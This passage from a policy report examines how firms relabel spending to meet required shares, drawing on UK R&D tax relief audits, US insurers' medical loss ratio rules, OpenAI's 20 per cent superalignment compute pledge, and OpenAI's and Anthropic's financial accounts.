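A second random programme, covering 2021–22, produced similar results. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) reports an overall rate of 17.6 per cent, and 25.8 per cent in the scheme for smaller companies. HMRC disallowed 30 per cent of claims completely. Error made up 91 per cent of the value claimed in hotels and catering, compared with 15 per cent in manufacturing. Companies claiming for the first time got 64 per cent of the value wrong, compared with 21 per cent for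 other companies.

These breakdowns are rough because each group contains few audited claims. For claims with less than £10,000 of spending, the estimated error was 78 per cent of the value in the first programme and 37 per cent in the second. The largest claims were the most accurate, and this pattern is more reliable. In both programmes, about three-quarters of claims for more than £1 million of spending were fully correct.

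Some tax agents take a share of the relief, which also gives them a reason to enlarge claims. In an illustrative example from HMRC, an agent suggests to a small restaurant that developing recipes counts as research. The restaurant receives £4,000, of which the agent keeps £1,600. A year later HMRC rejects the claim, and the restaurant must repay the full £4,000 with interest. But specialist agents can't explain most of the errors. In the first programme, companies with a specialist agent overclaimed 25 per cent of the value and companies without one 24 per cent. In the second, the gap was wider, at 28 and 21 per cent.

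### New rules and lower error rates

Britain has since made it harder to submit a vague claim. For accounting periods beginning on or after 1 April 2023, companies that are new to the relief or haven't claimed for a long time must notify HMRC before they claim, and no later than six months after the period ends. This prevents an agent from persuading a company to search several years of past spending for items that might pass as research.

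According to Tax Journal's *Additional guidance on meaning of R&D for tax purposes*, companies have also had to submit an additional information form with every claim since 8 August 2023. The form must describe their projects and identify any agent who helped. Before this, about half of claimants sent no supporting information. A named officer of the company must now take responsibility for the claim, and agents can no longer receive most payments on a client's behalf. HMRC had found that more than 90 per cent of claims with signs of fraud directed the payment to someone else's bank account.

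HMRC also increased its compliance staff for this relief from around 100 to more than 500, and checked 17 per cent of claims in 2023–24, up from 10 per cent a year earlier. The government made the scheme for smaller companies less generous in April 2023, then merged most of the relief into a single scheme for periods starting from April 2024. A separate scheme remains for smaller loss-making companies that spend heavily on research.

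Error rates have fallen considerably:

| Year | All research relief | Schemes for smaller companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | 24.4% | Random audits |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | 25.8% | Random audits |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | 14.7% | Random audits |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | 11.1% | Random audits |
| 2024–25 | 5.3% | 11.0% | Projection |
| 2025–26 | 5.3% | 11.0% | Projection |

The random audits cover small and medium-sized companies, and HMRC estimates errors by large businesses separately. The 2023–24 figure includes a third programme of 350 claims, all filed after the information form became compulsory. Officers had closed 334 of these cases and found errors in 109. HMRC puts the overall rate for that year between 3.8 and 11.1 per cent, so the true improvement could be smaller or larger than the table shows.

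The last two rows are less certain, because HMRC projected them from earlier audits and assumptions about the new rules. Its projections have so far been too high. Later audits lowered its first figures of 13.3 per cent for 2022–23 and 7.8 per cent for 2023–24. It will probably not have audit results for 2025–26 until its 2028–29 accounts. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts* reports that the projected £475 million of error and fraud for 2025–26 was still enough for the government's auditor to qualify its opinion on HMRC's accounts. The auditor has done so every year since HMRC first estimated these errors in 2019–20.

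The error rates for individual schemes can mislead, because many smaller companies that used to claim under their own scheme now claim under the merged one. This shift raised HMRC's projected error rate for the merged scheme and its predecessor from 3.1 to 4.4 per cent in 2025–26, while the overall rate stayed the same.

HMRC believes that the information form has reduced the number of faulty claims. This is plausible, since a restaurant, for example, may decide not to claim if it has to describe a scientific advance. But the form came in at about the same time as the extra staff, the lower relief and the restrictions on agents, and nobody has separated their effects. The cut in relief could have reduced relabelling by lowering the reward, even if nobody became better at recognising research.

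Stricter checks also affect companies that have done nothing wrong. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) urged HMRC not to pursue errors at the expense of genuine claims. In 2023–24, HMRC's checks took 246 days on average, and 23 per cent of them led to no adjustment.

Ingham (2026), in *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent as SME claims drop*, reports that the number of claims fell by 17 per cent in 2024–25, and by nearly 20 per cent among smaller companies, while the total relief claimed rose by 5 per cent to £8.2 billion. In an earlier fall, the value of claims dropped most in hospitality and the arts, where HMRC expects little research, and among claims with less than £20,000 of spending. That suggests the changes mostly discouraged claims that should not have been made, but HMRC can't confirm this because it can't audit claims that companies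 decided not to submit.

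## American health insurers and the spending they call quality improvement

American health insurers must spend a minimum share of their premiums on medical claims and quality improvement, or pay customers a rebate. Most of this spending goes on claims, which usually come with a bill from a doctor, hospital or pharmacy. Spending on quality improvement, such as helping patients manage a chronic disease, is much smaller and harder to check. Insurers do this work themselves or buy it in. The rule is probably the closest existing parallel to a minimum share for AI safety research, since it also rewards companies for reaching a percentage they calculate themselves.

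### How relabelling removes a rebate

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, introduced the requirement, which took effect in 2011. Regulators call the share the medical loss ratio:

Medical loss ratio = (claims + quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

The minimum medical loss ratio is generally 80 per cent for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85 per cent for those sold to large employers. Insurers calculate their ratios by averaging three years of figures, according to the *Report on the Medical Loss Ratio Examination of Tufts Associated Health Maintenance* (2025) by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the rule. Some states set a higher minimum, such as Massachusetts, where it was 88 per cent for individuals and small employers.

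Suppose an insurer collects $1,000 million from individual customers, after taxes and fees. Its ratio is 79 per cent, so it owes them 1 per cent of that amount, or $10 million. It then decides that $10 million of its office rent and computer costs support its quality work. The table shows the result in millions of dollars, ignoring the three-year average.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums after taxes and fees | 1,000 | 1,000 |
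| Claims | 780 | 780 |
| Quality improvement | 10 | 20 |
| Administrative costs | 150 | 140 |
| Medical loss ratio | 79% | 80% |
| Rebate | 10 | 0 |
| Profit after rebate | 50 | 60 |

In the cases McVay studied, shifting left net income unchanged. Here the insurer keeps every dollar it relabels until the ratio reaches 80 per cent, after which further relabelling gains it nothing.

Small errors matter most to an insurer just below the minimum. Tufts, a non-profit insurer in Massachusetts, reported a ratio of 84.9 per cent for large employers in 2019 and paid a rebate of $623,626. Examiners corrected the ratio to 84.4 per cent, mainly because of errors in claims, and the rebate rose to $3,741,479. Each tenth of a percentage point below the minimum added about $624,000 to the rebate.

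### What the regulation counts

*Activities that improve health care quality*, a federal regulation in the government's online eCFR, defines quality improvement. An insurer must design the activity to improve health quality and make good outcomes more likely, in ways that can be objectively measured and verified. It must direct the activity at individual customers or particular groups of them, though other people may benefit if this adds no cost. The activity must also rest on evidence-based medicine, accepted clinical practice or the criteria of a recognised body.

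In addition, the activity must have one of five primary purposes:

| Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|
| Better health outcomes and smaller disparities | Managing chronic disease, coordinating care |
| Fewer hospital readmissions | Planning a patient's discharge, counselling afterwards |
| Patient safety | Reducing infections caught in hospital, checking prescriptions for harmful interactions |
| Wellness | Coaching on smoking or obesity |
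| Better use of health data | Health information technology that meets a separate definition |

Some of these activities serve two purposes, since keeping patients out of hospital improves their health and saves the insurer money. Because the regulation names discharge planning as an example of quality improvement, examiners have less need to argue about why an insurer does it.

The regulation then lists 14 exclusions, starting with anything designed primarily to control or contain costs. It also excludes marketing, fraud prevention, claims-processing systems, checks on doctors' credentials and the cost of negotiating contracts with them. The last exclusion covers every activity the regulation does not expressly include, unless the insurer persuades the Secretary of Health and Human Services to approve it. This default is the opposite of the one at DXC, where a doubtful cost was included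 unless someone objected.

The regulation also let insurers count the cost of adopting a new set of diagnosis codes as quality improvement, but only up to 0.3 per cent of premiums. This cap limited how much an insurer could gain by counting other costs under the same item.

Which activities count as quality improvement is partly a policy choice. The definition for Medicare Advantage, a programme of private plans mostly for older people, includes fraud reduction, according to FindLaw's text. An insurer that sells both Medicare Advantage and commercial policies can therefore correctly count its fraud team as quality spending in its Medicare Advantage figures but not in its commercial ones.

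### What examiners found

CMS began examining insurers' ratios in 2015. According to its *MLR Examinations*, CMS checks some reports for omissions and questionable figures, and audits others in detail against the insurer's records.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees CMS, described the results when it changed the regulation in 2022. Some insurers counted only direct expenses, such as the salaries of staff who did quality work. Others added overheads, marketing, lobbying and the profits of outside suppliers. Some included the cost of calculating their quality spending. Many had no accurate way to work out how much of their indirect costs related to quality, and often chose a share arbitrarily. HHS had seen indirect costs inflate reported quality spending by 33 to 50 per cent.

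The regulation had always excluded marketing. It described in detail which activities counted as quality improvement, but not which costs an insurer could charge to them, and HHS blamed much of the inconsistency on this gap. An insurer could run a genuine programme for diabetic patients and still disagree with examiners about what share of its head office costs belonged to the programme.

CMS's *Report on the Medical Loss Ratio Examination of Network Health Plan* (2025) covers a Wisconsin insurer whose largest quality expense was staff salaries and benefits. The company couldn't produce adequate studies of how employees spent their time, so examiners relied on job titles, job descriptions and the share of time the company had assigned to quality work. They accepted most of the spending they tested, but removed about $4.0 million over three years because the activities did not qualify as quality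 improvement. They removed another $0.9 million that the company had spent on an affiliate's Medicare customers.

Network Health's ratio for individual customers fell from 92.4 to 73.3 per cent, and the insurer owed them a rebate of $3.8 million. Most of the reduction in the numerator came from errors in claims, and only about 2 per cent came from quality spending. CMS did not publish its report correcting the 2017 figures until December 2025.

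Examiners found that Tufts had recorded $11.1 million of genuine quality improvement spending as claims, which did not change the ratio because both categories count towards it. Tufts had also counted about $130,000 of credential checks as quality improvement. Credential checks are expressly excluded from that category, so examiners could easily establish the error without asking why Tufts did them.

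An insurer can also put a cost in the right category but assign it to the wrong customers. Tufts assigned $982,000 too much in quality spending to individual and small-employer policies, which had the higher minimum ratio. It argued that these policies cost more to administer, but couldn't justify the weighting it had used. Neither report accuses Tufts of deliberate misreporting, and some of the errors lowered the reported ratio.

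### The direct-cost rule

In May 2022 HHS limited the category to spending "directly related" to quality improvement. The department's explanations draw the line as follows:

| Counts as quality improvement | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits, for the share of time employees spend on quality work | Salaries of executives and lawyers |
| Software designed and used mainly for quality reporting | A general software licence for someone who does some quality work |
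| An outside supplier's direct costs | The supplier's overheads and profit |

Insurers also can't count office rent, utilities, company parties or wall art as quality improvement. HHS reasoned that an insurer would pay for most of these things even if it did no quality work. Because the exclusion covers all office costs, examiners don't need to look into individual leases the way DXC's reviewers would have had to.

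The rule still leaves room for disagreement about salaries. An insurer can count nurses' salaries as quality improvement in proportion to the time they spend on a quality programme, even if it might have employed the same nurses without one. The accuracy of the figure therefore depends on time records, which Network Health did not have.

HHS forecast that the rule would increase rebates or reduce premiums by $49.8 million a year. It used figures for 2019 and assumed that indirect costs inflated quality spending by 41.5 per cent, the midpoint of the range its examiners had seen, at half of the insurers that reported quality spending. HHS admitted that it didn't know how many insurers included indirect costs, so the estimate depends on the examined insurers being typical of the rest.

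Under an earlier rule, starting with the 2017 reporting year, insurers could claim a flat 0.8 per cent of premiums as quality improvement instead of itemising what they had spent. An insurer that took this option had no reason to relabel its rent as quality improvement, but it received the credit even if it had done no quality work. A federal court struck down the option in March 2021, and HHS again required insurers to itemise their spending, starting with the 2020 reporting year.

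According to *Prohibited Costs in QIA*, a page by the consultancy Myers and Stauffer, CMS also applies the direct-cost principle to outside suppliers in Medicaid managed care. Medicaid is the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

The definition of quality improvement spending for commercial insurers has not changed since 2022. A January 2025 rule revised the ratio and rebate calculations for certain plans whose customers are underserved and have high health needs, according to IFEBP's *CMS Issues Final Rule on HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters* (2025). The rule's contents list in the Federal Register (2025) includes the sections on definitions, claims and rebates, but not the one on quality improvement.

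In February 2026, CMS asked for comments on adjusting the minimum ratio for individual policies (CMS, 2026). The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, strongly opposed imposing a lower minimum on states that had not asked for one. The main provisions listed in CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule* (2026), published in May, include no change to the ratio.

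### Over-estimated claims

An insurer can also avoid a rebate by overestimating its medical claims, which is closer to accrual management than to classification shifting. When it calculates its ratio, some of the year's medical bills have not arrived or are still in dispute, so it has to estimate them. If the hypothetical insurer puts its claims at $790 million and they turn out to be $780 million, it reaches 80 per cent without relabelling anything.

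Eastman, Eckles and Van Buskirk (2018), in *Accounting-Based Regulation*, tested whether insurers did this. Because of the three-year average, insurers report each year's claims again in later filings, when they know more about the true cost. Fisher College of Business' *Health insurers are over-reporting the cost of benefits* explains that the researchers compared the first estimates with these revisions. Their data covered several hundred insurers before and after the Affordable Care Act. They compared insurers that stood to avoid a rebate with others that had no such incentive, because an insurer might over-estimate its claims simply out of caution.

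Insurers consistently lowered their claims estimates afterwards when an accurate estimate would have triggered a rebate. Eastman and colleagues inferred that about 14 per cent of insurers with an incentive to over-estimate did so deliberately. The evidence was strongest for publicly traded companies, especially those with poor financial reporting. Rebates in the sample were about 10 per cent, or $219 million, too low over five years. The researchers estimated a shortfall of roughly $400 million for all insurers.

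They couldn't tell which insurers had acted deliberately, since an honest estimate can also turn out too high. CMS's examiners could identify about $1 million of overestimated payments to doctors and hospitals at Tufts because the company had explicitly added a safety margin, which leaves more evidence than pessimistic assumptions do.

The 14 per cent figure can't be applied to misclassified quality spending. Over-estimated claims come to light when the real bills arrive, but no later bill reveals that an insurer's quality spending was really office rent. The available estimates of what customers lose therefore rest on very different evidence:

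| Practice | Estimated loss to customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting indirect costs as quality improvement | $49.8 million a year | HHS's assumptions, based on examinations |
| Over-estimating claims | About $80 million a year | Later revisions to insurers' own figures |

The remedies also differ. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Insurers are overestimating costs lowering rebates owed to policyholders* quotes Eckles suggesting that regulators count only claims that insurers have paid, or make insurers pay later for over-estimates. Either change would remove most of the gain from a high estimate, but would not affect an insurer that had paid its rent and called it quality improvement.

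Insurers can also raise the ratio by spending more on claims. *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care*, a working paper, reports that claims costs rose almost one-for-one with an insurer's distance below the new minimum. They rose by 7 per cent for individual policies and 2 per cent for group policies, while premiums did not change. Patients may not have received more care, because claims costs also rise when insurers pay higher prices for the same care.

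The rule may also have encouraged insurers already above the minimum to spend a smaller share of premiums on care. Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe (2020), in *Health Insurers’ Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act*, found that plans managed their ratios towards the minimum from both above and below. Chinese companies similarly gathered at the research thresholds, but the evidence there was of companies moving up to them.

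### Paying a company with the same owner

Some insurers belong to groups that also own clinics or hospitals. Such a group can record some of its profit as the insurer's spending on claims without misclassifying anything. Suppose the hypothetical insurer's parent also owns a chain of clinics, and the clinics charge the insurer $10 million more for the same care.

| Millions of dollars | Old prices | Higher prices |
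|---|---|---|
| Claims | 780 | 790 |
| Medical loss ratio | 79% | 80% |
| Rebate | 10 | 0 |
| Insurer's profit after rebate | 50 | 50 |
| Extra profit at the clinics | 0 | 10 |

The insurer is no better off than if it had paid the rebate, but its parent has $10 million more. Each claim is a payment for real treatment, with a genuine invoice. A stricter definition of quality improvement would not change this, because the money is never counted as quality improvement.

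The direct-cost rule does prevent a similar arrangement for quality work. If the parent owns a wellness company, the insurer can't count that company's profit, because HHS treats an outside supplier of quality work as standing in for the insurer. HHS refused to treat doctors and hospitals the same way, arguing that quality improvement is the insurer's job but clinical care is the provider's. A clinic's profit can therefore count as part of the price of treatment.

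For some claims, the regulation lets an insurer count only what an intermediary passes on to the provider. Network Health had counted everything it paid the company that managed its prescription claims, including about $10.8 million over three years that the company had not passed on to pharmacies. CMS's examiners removed that amount. But this method can't isolate the profit of a clinic that treats patients itself, because the clinic doesn't pay another provider an amount that examiners could compare with its price. They would have to compare its prices with those of independent clinics, and a higher price might reflect better care or sicker patients.

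HHS acted against a cruder version of this relabelling. Its examiners found insurers paying doctors' groups or hospitals a "bonus" when the insurer's medical loss ratio fell below the minimum or its profits exceeded a set level. Some of these bonuses went to a holding company that treated no patients. Under such an arrangement, an insurer might never owe a rebate, however little it spent on care. Since 2022, the regulation has expressly counted bonuses as claims only if they depend on clearly defined, measurable and documented clinical or quality standards.

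HHS estimated that this clarification would be worth $12 million a year to customers. It didn't know how many insurers used such bonuses, so it assumed that the largest 5 per cent of bonuses, relative to claims, might be suspect. It acknowledged that improper bonuses are hard to spot in insurers' reports, which give a total for each state and market and don't describe the bonus schemes. One commenter warned that insurers could still direct more spending to their own clinics, and HHS said it would consider the effect of common ownership.

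### Useful work that does not count

Most commenters on the direct-cost rule supported it, but some thought it too narrow. They pointed out that staff need offices, equipment and computers to do quality work, and that excluding suppliers' profits could discourage insurers from hiring experts. Commenters also worried about bonus schemes that reward doctors for reducing the total cost of care. Another wanted an exception for payments that had kept medical practices solvent during the COVID-19 pandemic. HHS commended those payments but did not add the exception.

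HHS replied that the regulation controls only what insurers report, and that they remain free to spend on other things. This is a good answer for most insurers, whose ratios are above the minimum. But for an insurer below the minimum, the list affects what an activity costs. If the hypothetical insurer spends another $1 million on a listed activity, its rebate falls by $1 million, so the activity costs it nothing, whereas it would bear the whole cost of an unlisted one. It could ask for approval of a new activity, but it would first have to show that the activity served the regulation's purposes.

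Fraud prevention is the clearest example. An insurer normally recovers some of what it spends on fraud investigators by paying fewer false claims. But an insurer below the minimum owes a larger rebate when its claims fall, so it would pay for the investigators and its customers would get the savings. The regulation addresses this with a separate allowance that lets insurers add recovered fraudulent payments back into claims, up to the amount they spent on reducing fraud.

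## OpenAI's 20 per cent compute pledge and what AI developers' accounts show

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to safety research. It gave no formula for calculating that share and no way to check it, whereas federal rules give American health insurers a formula for their spending ratios and let examiners check the results. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the researchers Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a new team to work on superintelligence alignment, which means making AI systems much smarter than people do what people intend. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, and people who knew its work said it had never received anything close to the promised amount of compute.

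### Which compute, which years, which work

Leike and Sutskever worded the promise in two ways in their announcement. They first wrote that OpenAI was starting a team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they wrote that it was dedicating that compute "over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment, and that "many teams" would contribute.

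"Secured to date" seems to describe a fixed amount of compute that would not grow as OpenAI bought more. But a company can secure compute by running chips today or by contracting for chips that will arrive in three years, and the two amounts can differ enormously. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026. Twenty per cent of the commitments would be $160 billion, and 20 per cent of the six-month expense would be $1.8 billion.

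It was just as unclear how the compute would be spread over the four years. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned how to calculate its share. The pledge could have meant 20 per cent in each year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 supplied 100 units a year, and its total capacity then doubled annually. The first two readings would give the team the following:

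| Year | Total compute | 20% of the 2023 stock | Share of that year's total | 5% of the 2023 stock | Share of that year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 5 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 5 | 0.6% |

OpenAI could keep its promise with 5.3 per cent of its compute over four years on the more generous reading, or 1.3 per cent on the less generous one. Many people probably expected far more. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 per cent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". A reader who took this to include future purchases would expect 300 units in the example, 15 times as many as on the lowest reading. Leike also shortened the promise when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI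 Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

The announcement was clearer about which work did not count towards the pledge. OpenAI said the new team's research was in addition to its existing work on misuse, disinformation, bias and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. But it expected other teams to help with everything from developing new methods to "scaling them up to deployment", which could include training a commercial product.

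The team's main goal was also hard to separate from capability work. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as able as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its efforts. A system that good at alignment research would probably be good at other AI research too. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that all the compute used to train it counted towards the pledge.

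### The refused requests

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter and never gave the team anything near 20 per cent. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known internally as "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

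The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had lacked compute from the beginning. If that is right, the boardroom dispute does not fully explain the refusals, and OpenAI had probably never budgeted for the pledge. The sources also said that only Sutskever had enough influence to win compute for the team, which would not have mattered much if OpenAI had reserved the compute in advance.

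Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described an approach with more emphasis on testing models under development. The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes don't address the 20 per cent pledge.

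That summer, a group of American senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. The company replied that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, rather than the work of a single team. Altman repeated in August 2024 that OpenAI would give at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and treated the safety of current models as separate. A company-wide category could include training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, which OpenAI was doing anyway and needed to do to sell the product.

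The four years end in July 2027. If the pledge can be read as leaving most of the compute to the final year, OpenAI could still keep it, but the compute would not go to the team it created for the purpose.

### Why no outsider could check

Kahn's sources said that OpenAI failed to deliver the compute it had pledged, which is different from relabelling. To relabel, OpenAI would have had to report a safety figure that included other work, and there is no public evidence that it ever reported how much compute it had used towards the pledge. The broader wording of 2024 would make relabelling easier, but OpenAI did not misreport spending merely by changing the wording.

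Nobody outside OpenAI could have established either kind of failure. To check delivery, an outsider would have needed to know the size of the compute stock in July 2023 and how much each contributing team had used since. To check for relabelling, they would have needed a list of the projects OpenAI counted and a definition to compare them with. OpenAI published none of these, and even the team apparently had no agreed way to do the calculation. OpenAI's promise was voluntary and it owed nobody any records, whereas HMRC can demand records from a company that claims tax relief.

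Employees were better placed to notice a shortfall, but talking about it was risky. Kahn reports that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Kahn's sources still insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. At DXC, by contrast, the assistant controller had recorded objections on internal forms, which the SEC later used to reconstruct what happened.

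### Calls for a minimum share

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that this spending should be comparable to spending on capabilities, and estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

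Their proposal applies to a research budget, which includes salaries as well as compute and grows with the company, whereas OpenAI's pledge covered a share of the compute it already had. Safety research that needs many staff but little compute would make up a larger share of a budget than of compute. Anthropic's estimate of about 6 per cent, which excludes salaries, therefore doesn't show how far the company was from spending a third of its research budget on safety.

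"Ethical use" also makes the category wider than superintelligence alignment. Research on bias or disinformation could count towards the one-third target, although OpenAI excluded both from its 20 per cent pledge. A developer could therefore meet one target and miss the other with the same research programme.

More recent proposals tend to measure compute. The AI Futures Project wants a minimum share of compute to go to transparent safety research, and Dean and Larsen want independent audits of how developers divide their compute. Two prominent rules from 2025 require less. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give the people responsible for managing serious risks enough staff, money and compute, but sets no percentage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic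 risks, but not what they spend on it.

A legal minimum of a third would create a different incentive from China's research threshold. A Chinese company far below the threshold could do nothing and pay the normal tax rate, but a developer far below the minimum would have to change its spending, relabel it or break the law.

### The lines in OpenAI's accounts

A regulator that wanted to set a minimum share of research spending might start with developers' audited accounts. OpenAI's were leaked in June 2026. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reported figures from audited documents that the Financial Times had also verified.

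| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.00 | 17.20 |

Zitron's breakdown has no line for safety. Some safety spending is presumably under research and development, but that line would include both a safety researcher's salary and the cost of training the next version of ChatGPT.

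According to OpenAI's accounts, a minimum of a third of research and development spending would have cost it $6.4 billion in 2025, more than it spent on sales and marketing. Research spending also grew about two and a half times in a year, so a fixed share would require safety work to expand just as quickly. A company that could not hire enough safety researchers in time would be tempted to look for existing projects that might qualify.

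### How one supplier's bill reaches four lines

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which supplies much of its compute, show that the total is also a matter of judgement. According to calculations in Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*, Microsoft received about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue and 55 per cent of its research and development spending, but only 9 per cent of its sales and marketing spending.

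OpenAI's accounts classify costs by purpose rather than by what the company bought. Suppose a developer rents a thousand chips for a day. The rent is a research cost if the developer uses the chips to train a new model, and a cost of revenue if it uses them to answer questions from paying customers. If it uses them to answer questions from people trying a free version, it might treat the same rent as marketing, since free use attracts customers.

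Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion for research most likely paid for training models. The report doesn't explain the $527 million under sales and marketing. It could include compute for free users, or it could be for ordinary software or advertising.

Some uses of compute are hard to classify even with good records. A developer may test a new model by letting it answer some customers' questions, which serves those customers and produces research data. It may also run a second model that scans conversations for attempts to build weapons. That is safety work, but it happens every time a customer uses the product, so it may belong in cost of revenue. American accounting rules exclude routine improvements to an existing product from research and development, so a developer that retrains its model every few weeks has to decide which improvements are routine.

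The choice of total can affect a safety share more than any of these decisions. If OpenAI had spent a hypothetical $1 billion on safety research in 2025, it could have reported any of the following:

| Stated total | Amount | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development paid to Microsoft | $10.59 billion | 9.4% |
| All payments to Microsoft | $17.2 billion | 5.8% |
| All research and development | $19.18 billion | 5.2% |
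| All costs | $34.0 billion | 2.9% |

Moving costs between lines has a smaller but not trivial effect. If OpenAI decided that $2 billion of its research costs belonged in cost of revenue, the same $1 billion of safety spending would rise from 5.2 to 5.8 per cent of research and development. The new allocation might even be more accurate.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's filing of October 2026 groups at least some costs by what the company bought. EconoTimes reports a single $8.945 billion expense for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, which implies operating costs of about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up a little over half of those costs.

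A line like this makes it easier to see how much a developer spends on compute, because the company doesn't have to decide what each chip was for. But it hides how much of that spending goes to research and how much to serving customers. Parekh calculates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $2.51 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Serving customers could have become much cheaper, or sales could have outgrown research, and the single line doesn't show which.

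Analysts try to separate the compute that serves customers from the compute used for training and research. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* refers to a margin that would leave only 15 cents of cost per dollar of revenue. Since compute and infrastructure alone cost 48 cents per dollar in the second quarter, that margin must exclude a large part of the bill, probably the part for training and research. Calculating it therefore required someone to decide which compute served customers.

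Neither EconoTimes nor Parekh reports an expense line for safety. The 6 per cent estimate that Anthropic published separately can't be applied directly to the $8.945 billion, because it is a share of research and development compute and that total also covers other uses. If research and development accounted for half of the total, 6 per cent of that half would be $268 million for the half-year; if it accounted for 80 per cent, the figure would be $429 million. Both figures assume that the week in July was typical of the previous six months and that every unit of compute cost the same.

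Anthropic's adjusted figures show how much a company-defined measure can differ from the standard one. According to Parekh, the company reported adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the half-year, compared with the operating loss of $693 million, so it must have excluded about $2.3 billion of costs. Investors can judge that adjustment against the reported operating loss, but the accounts contain no comparable figure against which to judge a safety share.

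Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) argue in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the SEC should ask for more disclosure. They point out that over 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it compute. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each company or earns through each. These relationships could affect a safety share measured in money. If a cloud company charged Anthropic less for chips but took a larger commission on its sales, Anthropic's compute costs would fall and its selling costs would rise, even if it used the same number of chips.

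Strauss and O'Reilly base their argument on financial risk and the efficient use of capital, not safety. They expect Anthropic's filing to set a precedent for other AI companies that go public, so what the SEC accepts now may shape later filings. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft registration statement in June 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The public version should give more detail than the leaked figures.

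There is also a case for disclosing safety spending to investors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Someone buying its shares might reasonably want to know how much the company spends on that purpose.

But investors may prefer low safety spending, so a developer may not want to show them a large figure. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's filing played down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. Regulators and campaigners, however, would like safety spending to be high. A developer could therefore have reason to describe the same project as product development in a prospectus and as safety research in a policy statement. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, but accounts that do not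 list safety spending separately would not contradict either description.

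## How an AI developer could report capability work as safety spending

An AI developer could raise the share of spending it reports as safety in at least seven ways without changing any of its work. There is no public evidence that a developer has used any of them to mislead people, and a developer could defend each of them in good faith.

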